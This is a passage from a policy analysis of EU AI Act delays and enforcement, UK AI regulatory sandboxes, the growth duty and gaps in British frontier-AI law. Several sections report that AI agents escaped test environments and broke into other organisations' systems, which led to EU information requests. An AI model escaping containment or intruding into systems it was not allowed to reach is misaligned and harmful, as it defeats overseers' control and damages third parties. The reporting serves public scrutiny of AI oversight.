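The reduced registration still leaves outsiders with less information. A company can decide for itself that its system in a sensitive field, such as recruitment, is not high-risk because it performs only a minor task. Under the original Act, the public database would have included a short explanation of that decision. Instead, a journalist or a rejected job applicant will see only which of the Act's exceptions the company relied on, though authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

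In November 2025 more than 120 civil society organisations and trade unions, including the campaign network European Digital Rights, urged the Commission to halt its wider package of digital omnibus proposals, which they saw as deregulation presented as simplification. Their strongest point about the AI Act concerns the period before December 2027, when an employer can use a CV-sorting system whose maker has not met the Act's requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight. Discrimination and data protection laws still apply, but they mostly help applicants who already suspect that something went wrong.

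The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo makes the opposite complaint in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She argues that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the omnibus only postponed the problem. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

She is largely right about companies that sell recruitment or credit-scoring software, which must eventually meet nearly the same requirements. The regulation simplifies some paperwork but keeps the core duties on risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Her description fits machinery makers less well, and the high-risk duties no longer apply at all to products whose AI has stopped counting as a safety component.

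Her complaint is compatible with civil society's, because people lack the protections during the delay and firms face most of the same burden when it ends. Changing the date does not address either side's concern about what the law should require.

### The missing liability law

The delay matters more because the EU had also abandoned a proposed law that would have helped people sue over harm caused by AI. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, covered claims in which victims had to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim showed that a company had breached a relevant duty, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise.

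The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, saying that it foresaw no agreement, and formally did so that October. A revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers part of the gap by treating software as a product. It allows claims without proof of fault, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data. Someone unfairly rejected for a job by a biased system would generally need another legal basis for a claim. The withdrawn directive relied partly on breaches of the AI Act's duties, so the later postponement would have weakened it too.

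### What the legislators added or left alone

The regulation that postponed the high-risk duties also added the Act's ninth ban, on "nudifier" apps and other AI that generates sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended for this purpose, or by selling one without reasonable safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images with little technical effort. The ban therefore covers general image generators with poor controls as well as specialised apps. Users break it only if they generate the material on purpose.

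Most transparency duties started on time in August, including a duty to disclose deepfakes. Generative AI systems must also mark their output in a form that software can detect, but those on sale before August had until 2 December to comply. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, stresses that this extension applied to no other transparency duty. More than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code on marking and labelling AI content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

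The regulation gave the Commission's AI Office more power over AI systems. The office now supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same provider or another company in its group. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Its officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to give them access to a system. If a company does not comply, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. National authorities can ask the office to look into a suspected breach, and it must tell them within four months whether it will act.

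Central supervision should make it harder for a large company to exploit differences between 27 national regulators, but it also makes enforcement depend on one office's staff. Before its new powers began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to the news agency Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the Commission was adding another 38 people, so the EU was expanding its oversight staff while it postponed duties under the Act. The regulation requires "adequate resources" for the office but sets no figure and leaves funding to the normal budget process.

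### The first test of the remaining powers

The omnibus did not postpone the duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which began in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand documents, order corrective measures and commission independent evaluations, which may include access to a model's source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. A company can also be fined just for refusing a request for information or blocking an evaluation, a lawyer told The Next Web. A further regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

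Before August the Commission depended on companies' goodwill. It spent months seeking access to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, before the company agreed in June. In May a Commission spokesperson said the new powers would ensure access if needed, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July.

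Later in August the Commission used its powers for the first time, asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It sent requests to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. This first round therefore did not single out the two laboratories.

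The Commission's AI Office then sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said on 14 October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The office asked whether companies run models in environments that the models cannot escape. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisations in the EU.

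Five days earlier, the Commission's panel of independent scientific experts had held a special meeting on models escaping human control, as recorded on the Commission's page about the panel. Virkkunen said the same day that the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

Some lawyers doubt this, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore treats the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a laboratory.

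The Commission could reasonably reply that developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks that may arise from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. A company that already sells such models in the EU might breach this duty if it failed to consider that a test could go wrong. But this would be harder to argue if the escaped model was a new one the company had not yet released. The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but that phrase refers to planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, so an accidental escape does not fit it well.

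By early December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. People who spoke to Bloomberg said formal proceedings could begin that month or in January, according to a summary by Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission had used its power to demand information but had not yet fined either company. If the lawyers' doubts prove right, the cause will be an exemption in the original 2024 Act, not the omnibus.

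## What Britain's finance and medical device sandboxes measured

Most of the EU's AI sandboxes have not yet published results, but two older British schemes have. Economists have studied how firms fared after entering the 2016 sandbox run by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, has reported on two rounds of trials with AI products.

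### The FCA's sandbox

To enter the FCA's sandbox, a firm has to show that its product is meant for the British financial market, is genuinely new, should benefit consumers, needs a sandbox test and is ready for one. For each test, the FCA and the firm agree how long it will last, how many customers may take part and how the firm will protect customers, for example by explaining the risks and compensating anyone who loses money. A firm without a licence usually gets a restricted one that covers only the test.

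Firms in the scheme mainly receive advice on how existing rules apply to them. The FCA can also waive or modify its own rules for a test, but not statutes.

Firms must plan their exit before they start, so that customers do not lose out if a product fails. At the end of the trial, they report their results to the FCA. Even if the trial succeeds, they must ask the FCA to lift the restrictions on their licences before they can sell more widely.

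### What the funding study shows

The best-known evidence on the scheme is *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), which compares firms already in the sandbox with firms that entered later. Every firm in the comparison had therefore passed the FCA's entry tests at some point. A comparison with financial technology firms in general would have been misleading, because the FCA picks promising applicants.

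VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding* describes an earlier version of the study. That version used data from 2014 to mid-2019 and found that firms raised about 15% more capital, or $700,000, over the two years after entering the sandbox. Their chance of raising money in any given quarter rose from 6.1% to 9.2%. The 2024 article also found that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and filed more patents.

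The gains were larger for small and young firms, and smaller for firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law. The share of foreign investors rose after firms entered the sandbox. These results suggest that the sandbox helped by reducing investors' uncertainty about unfamiliar firms and by saving those firms legal costs.

The design accounts better for which firms get in than for when they apply. A firm may apply just as its business is taking off, and would then have raised more money anyway. Funding jumped sharply at entry, which is reassuring but does not rule this out, because a firm could time its application to coincide with a funding round.

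More importantly for safety, the study measures funding, not consumer harm. Investors might value a firm more highly because the regulator has admitted it, whether or not its product is good for customers. A firm can also survive by overcharging people, so survival does not show that its customers benefit. The researchers wrote in the column that it was too early to judge the effects on consumers or financial stability.

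Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found that the sandbox benefited others in the industry besides its participants. These benefits too are mainly of interest to firms and investors. Measuring harm would require following customers after the trials and comparing complaints, compensation and enforcement cases at sandbox firms with those at similar firms outside the sandbox.

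### Testing AI on real customers

The FCA has since added schemes specifically for AI. In 2025 it opened a "Supercharged Sandbox" with the chipmaker Nvidia, where firms can use computing power and data to experiment before they have a finished product. AI Live Testing, which began in October 2025, is for firms close to launching a product. The FCA's *FS25/5* (2025) describes plans for two groups of roughly five to ten firms each.

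The first group included the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander, according to Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms*. They explored uses such as financial advice, debt resolution and complaints handling, with technical help from the company Advai. The second group began testing in April 2026 and includes Barclays, Lloyds and UBS. Its projects range from money laundering checks to "agentic payments", in which an AI system pays on a customer's behalf. Retail Banker International (2026) reports that the trials involve real customers.

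These trials could produce the evidence on harm that the funding study lacks, because the FCA is watching live products and has made monitoring one of its main questions. It plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027 (FCA, 2026). The evaluation will be more informative if it covers customers' losses and the AI's mistakes as well as firms' opinions of the scheme.

### The AI Airlock's pilot

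The MHRA ran the pilot of its sandbox, the AI Airlock, from April 2024 to March 2025. About 40 developers applied and the agency chose five, one of which dropped out after becoming insolvent, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). The Airlock is a guidance sandbox, so the MHRA used the trials to find out where the law was unclear for AI, not to decide whether products met it.

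The pilot tested products in three settings. In simulation workshops, regulators, clinicians, lawyers and engineers discussed a specific problem. In virtual tests, developers ran their AI on real or artificial data in a digital environment. Real-world tests took place where staff would normally use the product, but its output played no part in decisions about patients. This kept patients safe, but it meant the pilot could measure only the AI's errors and how staff responded to them, not any harm that followed.

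#### Hallucination

SmartGuideline, made by AutoMedica, answers doctors' questions about official treatment guidelines. It uses a large language model, which can produce convincing but false statements, called hallucinations. To prevent these, SmartGuideline first retrieves relevant passages from the guidelines and bases its answer on them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

AutoMedica compared SmartGuideline with ChatGPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, and people checked all the answers. None of SmartGuideline's 436 answers contained a hallucination, compared with 23 of ChatGPT-4o's 436 (5.3%).

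An earlier version had also avoided hallucination, but its strict safety rules made it struggle with unfamiliar wording, and it failed to answer 35 of 413 questions. ChatGPT-4o answered all 80 questions it was asked. The developers reduced the number of unanswered questions to 5 of 436, but one about "referral criteria" for leg ulcers still got no answer, although the same question worded differently did. The MHRA's report treats a missing answer as carrying no clinical risk. This seems too generous, because a doctor who needs the guideline during an appointment may have to decide without it.

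The result also depends on the questions, which came from the same kinds of official sources that the product searches. OncoFlow, another product in the pilot, also retrieved guideline text but had a hallucination rate of 3.4%, so retrieval does not guarantee accuracy.

#### Explainability

OncoFlow prepares information for the meetings where specialists decide how to treat a cancer patient. The company wanted to know whether it had to choose between an AI that performed well and one whose reasoning doctors could follow. It tried simple rule-based software, a language model and a combination of the two, using 12,000 anonymised reports on breast cancer patients.

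The rule-based software was easier to explain but handled complicated reports poorly. The best language model setup extracted clinical details with up to 90% accuracy. OncoFlow then added tools that show which facts, such as whether the cancer had spread, most influenced the output.

In a survey of 16 clinicians, 75% said understanding the AI's reasoning was extremely important, and only one was comfortable accepting a recommendation without any reasoning. The survey did not test whether explanations help clinicians catch mistakes. A convincing explanation could even make a wrong answer harder to spot.

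#### Monitoring after sale

Newton's Tree makes a dashboard that monitors other companies' medical AI once hospitals are using it. The pilot tried the dashboard with software that reads chest X-rays at hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow. The dashboard tracked image quality, changes in the AI's output and how often staff agreed with the AI.

Agreement rose over time in Glasgow but stayed fairly stable in Leeds. The four readers in Glasgow were all trainees, and some of their sessions were at night. Leeds had three radiographers with over ten years' experience and one trainee, who worked office hours. The report's summary describes the Glasgow result as over-reliance on AI.

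The evidence for this is weaker than the summary implies. The analysis was unfinished, and the detailed account says only that the trend may point to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough thought. One unusual reader among the four could have produced the trend, or the trainees could have learned that the AI was usually right. Still, the trial shows that a dashboard can detect a change in staff behaviour that a pre-sale test would miss.

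#### Artificial data

The fourth company, Philips, used a language model to write 4,000 artificial radiology reports and another model to help judge their quality. The MHRA warned that this can be circular, because both models may make the same errors. Philips ran out of time to check the clinical accuracy of the product feature that the reports were meant to test.

### The second phase

The MHRA chose seven products from 51 applications for the second phase, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026. Four of the seven took part only in simulation workshops, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

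The most useful result came from TORTUS, which listens to medical consultations and writes the notes. The law regulates software by its intended purpose, so software that only takes notes faces lighter rules than software that influences diagnosis. TORTUS went beyond its intended purpose in about 39% of real-world notes without active safeguards, and in 20% with them. A manufacturer's stated purpose for its product is therefore a poor guide to what a language model will do.

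One of TORTUS's safeguards, meant to stop people manipulating the AI, worked well in virtual tests but had no significant effect in real use, because real users were not trying to manipulate it. Another, which removed hallucinated content, worked in both settings.

Workshop participants also doubted that human checking would stay effective. As an AI proves reliable, staff may check it less carefully and miss its remaining mistakes. The MHRA's report suggests that manufacturers monitor this, for example by measuring how long staff spend reviewing each output.

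### What a clean trial can show

SmartGuideline gave 436 answers without a hallucination, but a trial that small can't show that the risk is zero.

If 500 people use a product in a sandbox and none suffers serious harm, the 95% upper bound on the risk per user is about 0.6%. This assumes that every user has the same risk *p* and that harm to one person does not affect the risk to another. The chance of a trial with no serious harm is then (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. If the risk were higher, more than 95% of such trials would include at least one serious harm.

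The rule of three estimates an upper limit on the rate of serious harm by dividing 3 by the number of users. For 500 users, the limit is 0.6%, which would mean 6,000 serious harms among a million users. The true number could be zero, but the trial alone cannot rule out 6,000.

Products that cause harm less often are even more likely to pass. If a product seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a trial with 500 people would still find no serious harm about 61% of the time. Among a million users, the product would seriously harm about 1,000.

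| Users in the trial, none harmed | 95% upper bound on risk | Harms per million users at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The same calculation for SmartGuideline gives 3/436, so its true hallucination rate could be as high as 0.7%, or about 7 in 1,000 answers. The MHRA similarly warns in its pilot report that hallucinations may be rare in testing, and that reporting after sale therefore matters.

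The problem is most serious when a government makes a trial's exemption permanent, as British ministers want to be able to do under their planned cross-economy sandbox powers. A permanent exemption removes the limit on customers that capped the damage during the trial, usually ends the close supervision, and extends to firms that never took part. The bound of 0.6% applies only if later users and firms resemble those in the trial, and if any harm would have appeared before the trial ended. A biased credit decision, for example, may take years to come to light.

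Supporters of exemptions can fairly reply that the old rule also carried risks. If the existing service seriously harms 1% of its users, a new one with an upper bound of 0.6% on that risk is probably an improvement. The type of harm matters too, because a 0.6% risk of a late payment is much easier to accept than a 0.6% risk of a missed cancer. But to make this comparison, the government needs data on the existing service and has to state how much risk it will accept.

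A more cautious approach would relax the rule in stages. If a trial with 500 people goes well, the government could let 5,000 use the product, then 50,000, and require firms to report harm at each stage. The exemption would lapse unless the evidence justified renewing it. This is slower than a single permanent change, but each stage gives officials more evidence and limits how many people a mistake can hurt.

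### From trials to rules

The Airlock's pilot led to 40 recommendations, most of them for clearer guidance. They cover how developers should test for hallucination, how to explain AI decisions to different audiences, and when a monitoring system should raise an alarm. Rules that changed because of the trials are harder to find.

New regulations on monitoring medical devices after sale came into force soon after the pilot, but legislators had drafted them before its report came out, so the pilot cannot have led to them. After the pilot ended, a parallel programme that had worked with the Airlock team released an expert report on artificial data that addressed one of the Airlock's recommendations.

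Woodnewton, the research agency that evaluated the second phase, found that participants were satisfied with how the MHRA ran it. They were most consistently concerned that the trials had not yet led to clearer guidance and policy. The MHRA concluded that turning findings into lasting regulatory change would be a defining challenge for the third phase.

The trials have fed into a larger review by the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body without legal powers that the MHRA set up in September 2025. Of the 761 responses to its call for evidence, 73% disagreed that current regulation was sufficient, according to the health technology news site HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The respondents were not a random sample, but they generally did not ask regulators to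 leave AI alone.

The Commission's final report, the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), came out on 10 September. According to HTN, it recommended staged authorisation, in which selected healthcare providers could use a product under extra safeguards while its maker gathered the evidence for full approval. The arithmetic of small trials supports a similarly gradual approach. The Commission also wanted more regular reporting on how AI devices perform and more use of sandboxes.

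On 6 October the government accepted all 44 recommendations, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). Some of the changes will still need legislation. The same day, the MHRA opened applications for the third phase of the Airlock, which focuses on monitoring products after sale.

If ministers carry out these plans, the Airlock will have helped to loosen some rules and tighten others. One recommendation from the second phase would let manufacturers agree certain future updates with certifiers in advance and then make them without a new assessment each time. Under others, firms would be expected to check throughout a product's life that it still does only what they say it does.

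On 23 November, the MHRA and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on treatments, launched a sandbox that extends the scheme to chatbots and other mental health technology. The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research suggesting that 37% of adults have used an AI chatbot to support their mental health. Some of those chatbots fall outside medical device law, so a sandbox run by a device regulator may not cover them.

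### Selection, closeness and cost

Both schemes have the selection problem common to sandboxes. Applicants to the Airlock's pilot needed their own data and, for virtual or real-world tests, their own testing environment. Evaluators from the University of Nottingham found that the chosen firms already had well-developed ideas about the regulatory problem.

The selection of firms matters a great deal if officials use the trial to estimate how safe a whole market would be under looser rules. It matters less if they are looking for gaps in the rules, because a rule that confuses a well-prepared firm will probably confuse others too.

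The regulators' closeness to firms is a more serious problem. In the pilot, MHRA staff met the firms at least weekly, the firms ran the tests, and the agency saw neither their test data nor their technical files. Firms told the evaluators that taking part had raised their profile and made them look more legitimate. Firms in the FCA's scheme gain a similar advantage, which the funding study valued at about $700,000 on average. A regulator may find it awkward to take action later against a firm it has helped in this way.

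The MHRA did take precautions. Members of its oversight committees signed confidentiality agreements and declared their interests, and outside evaluators reviewed each phase. One person involved described the committee and the Airlock team as a "firewall" between the certifiers and the companies. These measures should prevent the agency from favouring a particular firm, but they do less to stop it gradually adopting the industry's view of which rules are a problem. It is more reassuring that the agency published unflattering results, such as TORTUS's 39%, and the weaknesses of its own tests.

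The trials also take a lot of staff time. In the pilot, each product had its own case manager, two people reviewed every application, and the evaluators described the workload as intensive at times. The pilot produced detailed results on four products. Technical experts in the second phase wanted tests to last 6 to 12 months, so more reliable trials would take more staff time.

Participants in the pilot pointed out that firms would have had to do much of the testing anyway, which addresses the burden on firms but not on the regulator. The health department's decision to fund the Airlock for three years from April 2026 helps more, because the MHRA doesn't have to take the money from inspections, though it may still have to take staff from them.

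## Britain's growth duty, AI Growth Lab and missing frontier law

Britain's medical device and finance regulators run their sandboxes almost entirely within existing law. Ministers now want the power to set laws aside during sandbox trials, and want regulators to give economic growth more weight. Since 2024 ministers have also talked about binding rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, but Parliament has passed none.

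### From the growth duty to the AI Growth Lab

The Deregulation Act 2015 created the growth duty, which requires regulators to consider growth and the importance of acting only when necessary and in proportion. Ministers applied the duty to a list of regulators in 2017 and added those for energy, water and communications in 2024.

In January 2026 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported that the growth duty had changed how regulators worked, but that the departments in charge had no data showing a material effect on growth. It also counted at least ten government-wide initiatives since 2005 to make regulation cheaper. The report examined growth, so it doesn't settle whether safety suffered.

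In March 2023 the Conservative government published a white paper on a "pro-innovation" approach to AI. It proposed that existing regulators, rather than a new one, apply five principles to AI in their own fields. According to *Governance of AI*, a 2024 Commons committee report, these cover safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to contest decisions and get redress. The government expected a later law to oblige regulators to have regard to the principles, but none followed. A regulator with the growth duty must therefore consider growth when it deals with an AI product, but has no matching legal duty to consider the AI principles. Its founding statute may still make safety its main purpose.

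Labour took office in July 2024 after promising binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that month, which set out its legislative plans, the new government said it would seek "appropriate legislation" for those developers but named no bill.

The government's next big AI document, the AI Opportunities Action Plan, was about growth. The technology investor Matt Clifford wrote it, and the government published it in January 2025 and accepted its recommendations. The plan called for regulatory sandboxes. It also suggested that, if milder measures failed, a central body with a higher tolerance for risk could issue sandbox licences that override sector regulators' rules.

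The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology developed that idea in *AI Growth Lab*, a call for evidence issued in October 2025. The Lab would be a sandbox for testing AI under regulatory exemptions across the economy, and would recommend permanent reforms where trials succeed.

The case for the Lab rests partly on doubtful numbers. DSIT expected participants to attract 6.6 times as much investment as they would without a sandbox, a figure it credits to the OECD, but a study that compared firms entering the FCA's sandbox at different times found a gain of about 15%. DSIT also cites the FCA's programme, which it says brought products to market 40% faster, as evidence for sandboxes that modify statutes. But the FCA cannot waive statutes, so if the figure is right, it supports the advisory kind of sandbox that the Lab is meant to improve on.

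### The strongest example

DSIT makes a better argument with its example of medical scans. Under British radiation rules, identifiable, registered professionals must take legal responsibility for each X-ray or CT scan, including its interpretation. Because software cannot be registered, AI can flag a possible tumour or draft a report but cannot lawfully read a scan on its own, however accurate it becomes.

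Nearly 750,000 patients' imaging cases went more than four weeks without a report over the past year, according to the UK government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026). Demand for scans is growing by about 7% a year and the radiology workforce by about 3.9%. The notes also cite evidence that each four-week delay in starting cancer treatment raises the risk of death by around 10%. If an AI reads certain scans as well as a radiologist does, requiring a human reader will harm some patients by delaying their care.

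Guidance cannot remove the barrier this rule creates, because a company in an advisory sandbox could learn exactly what the law requires and still be unable to sell its product. An exemption would produce evidence on what happens without the second reader, which no trial within the rules can supply.

The requirement for a human reader is also a safety rule, however, and this creates a difficulty for the safeguards that DSIT proposed.

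### Which protections would be off limits

In its call for evidence, DSIT proposed that legislation should name "red lines", rules that no trial could modify. It intended these to include consumer protections, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property rights. People could still sue or claim compensation in the usual ways, and any rules a trial did not modify would still apply.

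A red line around safety provisions would, if read literally, rule out the trial of AI in radiology. DSIT must have meant something narrower, perhaps that a trial could replace one safety measure with another but not lower the overall standard of safety. That would be a reasonable rule, but unlike a fixed list, it requires somebody to judge in each case whether the replacement is as safe. The consultation question on red lines gives human rights, consumer rights, workers' protection and intellectual property as examples, but not safety.

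Later documents are vaguer. The May 2026 briefing notes promise "strict safeguards", including protections for consumers, workers and human rights, but do not mention red lines or intellectual property. In its July pamphlet for businesses, the UK government lists "maintaining standards and protections" among the controls on a trial, but does not name any law that would stay in force. The red lines could return in the legislation, but until then the firmest published commitment is from a consultation that closed in January 2026.

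### Who would approve a trial, and what Parliament could do

Ministers plan to create the powers through the Regulating for Growth Bill, announced in the King's Speech on 13 May 2026. Under the scheme DSIT outlined, an Act would give ministers the general power, and they would then create each sandbox through secondary legislation stating which regulations the trial modifies and for how long. Each participating firm would get a licence with its own limits, monitoring and safeguards.

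DSIT left open who would issue the licences and supervise the firms. In one model, one Lab run by central government would do both, advised by a committee of regulators. In the other, the regulator closest to the product would lead. A central Lab could build up AI expertise that some regulators lack, and it would suit products that fall under several regulators. But the Lab's purpose would be to get AI products to market, and it would also decide when a trial had become too dangerous to continue. A health or finance regulator would have a safety duty to weigh against that purpose.

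Members of Parliament would have limited influence over individual trials. They can accept or reject secondary legislation but usually cannot amend it, and the Commons rejected none between 1979 and the 2024 election.

This matters more when a trial ends, because DSIT was considering letting ministers make successful changes permanent through secondary legislation as well, "subject to appropriate parliamentary scrutiny". It argued that otherwise a product that was lawful during the trial would become unlawful the day after. That is a real problem, but ministers could solve it by extending the exemption for the firms in the trial while Parliament debated an ordinary bill. It does not justify quickly giving every other firm the same freedom. A few hundred safe uses in a trial cannot rule out harms that would occur often across a whole market.

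The Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006 is an existing British model for a more careful power. It lets ministers change Acts of Parliament by order to reduce burdens, but the minister must first be satisfied that the change does not remove "any necessary protection" and strikes a fair balance between the public interest and anyone it harms. Parliamentary committees can insist on a slower procedure. Courts could enforce similar tests in the new Bill, but a challenge would be much harder if the Bill contained only a promise that trials will be safe.

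The government has been moving towards less consultation generally. On 7 September the Chancellor, John Healey, told ministers that public consultations are not always required and instructed the government to embrace risk where necessary, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026). Departments may still seek views in other ways, but a patient group or trade union could have fewer formal chances to object before a trial becomes law.

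### The stronger growth duty

The Bill's stronger growth duty would cover the Environment Agency, the Health and Safety Executive and Natural England, which protects wildlife and landscapes. The UK government describes the duty as a "clear, statutory mandate to prioritise growth". Ministers would define what growth means in each field through strategic steers, and regulators would have to report on what they had done.

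The same notes state that regulators "must continue to prioritise their core duties", but an agency cannot put both growth and its core duties first when they conflict. If an inspector doubts that an AI-controlled warehouse robot is safe enough around staff, the present duty requires the inspector to consider growth but still allows them to restrict the robot. Under the new duty, the decision could depend on the wording of the Act and on a minister's steer about robotics.

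The National Audit Office identified this weakness before ministers announced the Bill. It found that the Treasury and the business department were not helping other departments spell out how much risk they would accept, which can make it hard for regulators to meet expectations. In June the Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises public spending, concluded that the two departments lacked a "robust plan" for cutting the cost of regulation, as reported in Civil Service World's *Government 'needs clearer plan' to deliver growth through regulatory reform* (2026). The government's answer is to tailor the steers to each sector instead of giving all regulators the same guidance, according to its *Regulation action plan progress report* (2026). Specific steers could help if they tell a regulator which risks to accept. If published, they would also make it easier to see when a minister had asked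 a regulator to accept too much risk.

Even some supporters of reform seem to dislike the growth duty. The Long Finance commentator who welcomed the Bill's sandbox powers spent three years developing proposals for a broader bill on regulators, but thinks one of the new Bill's two measures will do more harm than good. The commentator's praise for the sandboxes implies that this measure is the growth duty.

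The reporting requirement could also bias decisions toward growth, because regulators must count their contributions to growth but may have no figures on harm to weigh against them. The Health and Safety Executive publishes annual statistics on workplace deaths and injuries, but Britain has no comparable official count of harm caused by AI.

### A Bill still to come

In May the law firm Pinsent Masons wrote in *King's Speech* that it expected the government to introduce the Bill over the coming months. The Leader of the Commons included it in an official list of the session's bills, which the UK Parliament (2026) published on 14 May. In September HM Treasury still said the Bill would deliver the sandbox powers, "ready to deploy next year". By early December there was no sign that ministers had introduced the Bill.

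Until Parliament passes the Bill, the Lab has no new power to set statutes aside. This limits its first pilot, for which the government chose legal services, because the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves some work, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people and firms. A pilot can advise firms on those limits, and regulators can use any flexibility they already have over their own rules, but the reservation would still apply.

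Existing law is also less of an obstacle than it may seem. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield AI, a firm that uses a language model to help small businesses recover debts through the courts. Clients approve each step, the system is not allowed to suggest case law, and named solicitors remain accountable. The regulator did not need an exemption to authorise the firm. If the legal services pilot finds that most obstacles can be resolved under existing law, the case for a power to disapply statutes would be weaker.

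### Ten gaps in the law on frontier AI

The growth duty and the Lab mainly concern firms that use AI in regulated markets. Developers of frontier models face a different problem in Britain, where few rules apply specifically to them. In January 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that existing law on data protection, competition, equality and online safety already applied to AI systems (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

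The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by MPs and peers, called the legal landscape "patchy and confused", with no single body co-ordinating the regulators. It also found that large AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to identify a fault.

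On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its list of ten gaps in the regime for frontier AI. The governing Labour Party holds seven of the committee's eleven seats, so the criticism did not come mainly from the opposition. The table lists each gap beside the nearest EU provision, because EU law is the closest comparison.

| Gap in Britain | Nearest EU provision |
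|---|---|
| No definition of the harms to prevent and the level of risk to accept | The AI Act defines systemic risk, but a voluntary code lets developers set their own limits |
| No statutory power to gain access to models | The Commission can demand access in order to evaluate a model |
| No independent verification of safety claims | The Commission can appoint independent experts |
| No controls on training, internal use and containment | Developers must address risks from development, but lawyers dispute how far this covers unreleased models |
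| No required safety evidence before release | Developers must test the most capable models and document the results, but need no approval to release them |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents |
| No power to stop a dangerous model | The Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release, such as publishing a model's weights for anyone to download | The most capable open models lose exemptions that other open models have |
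| Unclear liability and redress | Product liability law covers software, but the EU abandoned its AI liability directive |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | EU whistleblower law covers people who report breaches of the AI Act |

EU rules address most of these gaps, though several only partly, and the Commission has barely tested them. The rules are weakest on training and internal use, where the July 2026 escapes from test environments happened. Copying them would therefore leave Britain with some of the same problem.

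The gap in whistleblower protection depends partly on the lack of legal duties on AI developers. British law already protects workers who disclose a danger to health and safety or a breach of a legal obligation. But an employee who reports that an AI company has broken only its own voluntary safety promises may have no legal breach to point to. New duties on developers would therefore strengthen whistleblowers' position even without a change to employment law.

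The committee sees safety and growth as compatible. It argues that Britain will get the full benefit of AI only if the technology spreads through the economy, which will not happen unless people trust it. Ministers make a similar argument for sandboxes, but they and the committee differ over whether trust requires binding rules on developers or can come from careful trials of the products built on their models.

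### The October clause

The government has not ruled out all legislation, and in October 2026 it proposed a clause on AI in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Bill, introduced in November 2025, updates the security rules for essential services such as energy, transport and health. It extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and tightens deadlines for reporting serious cyber incidents.

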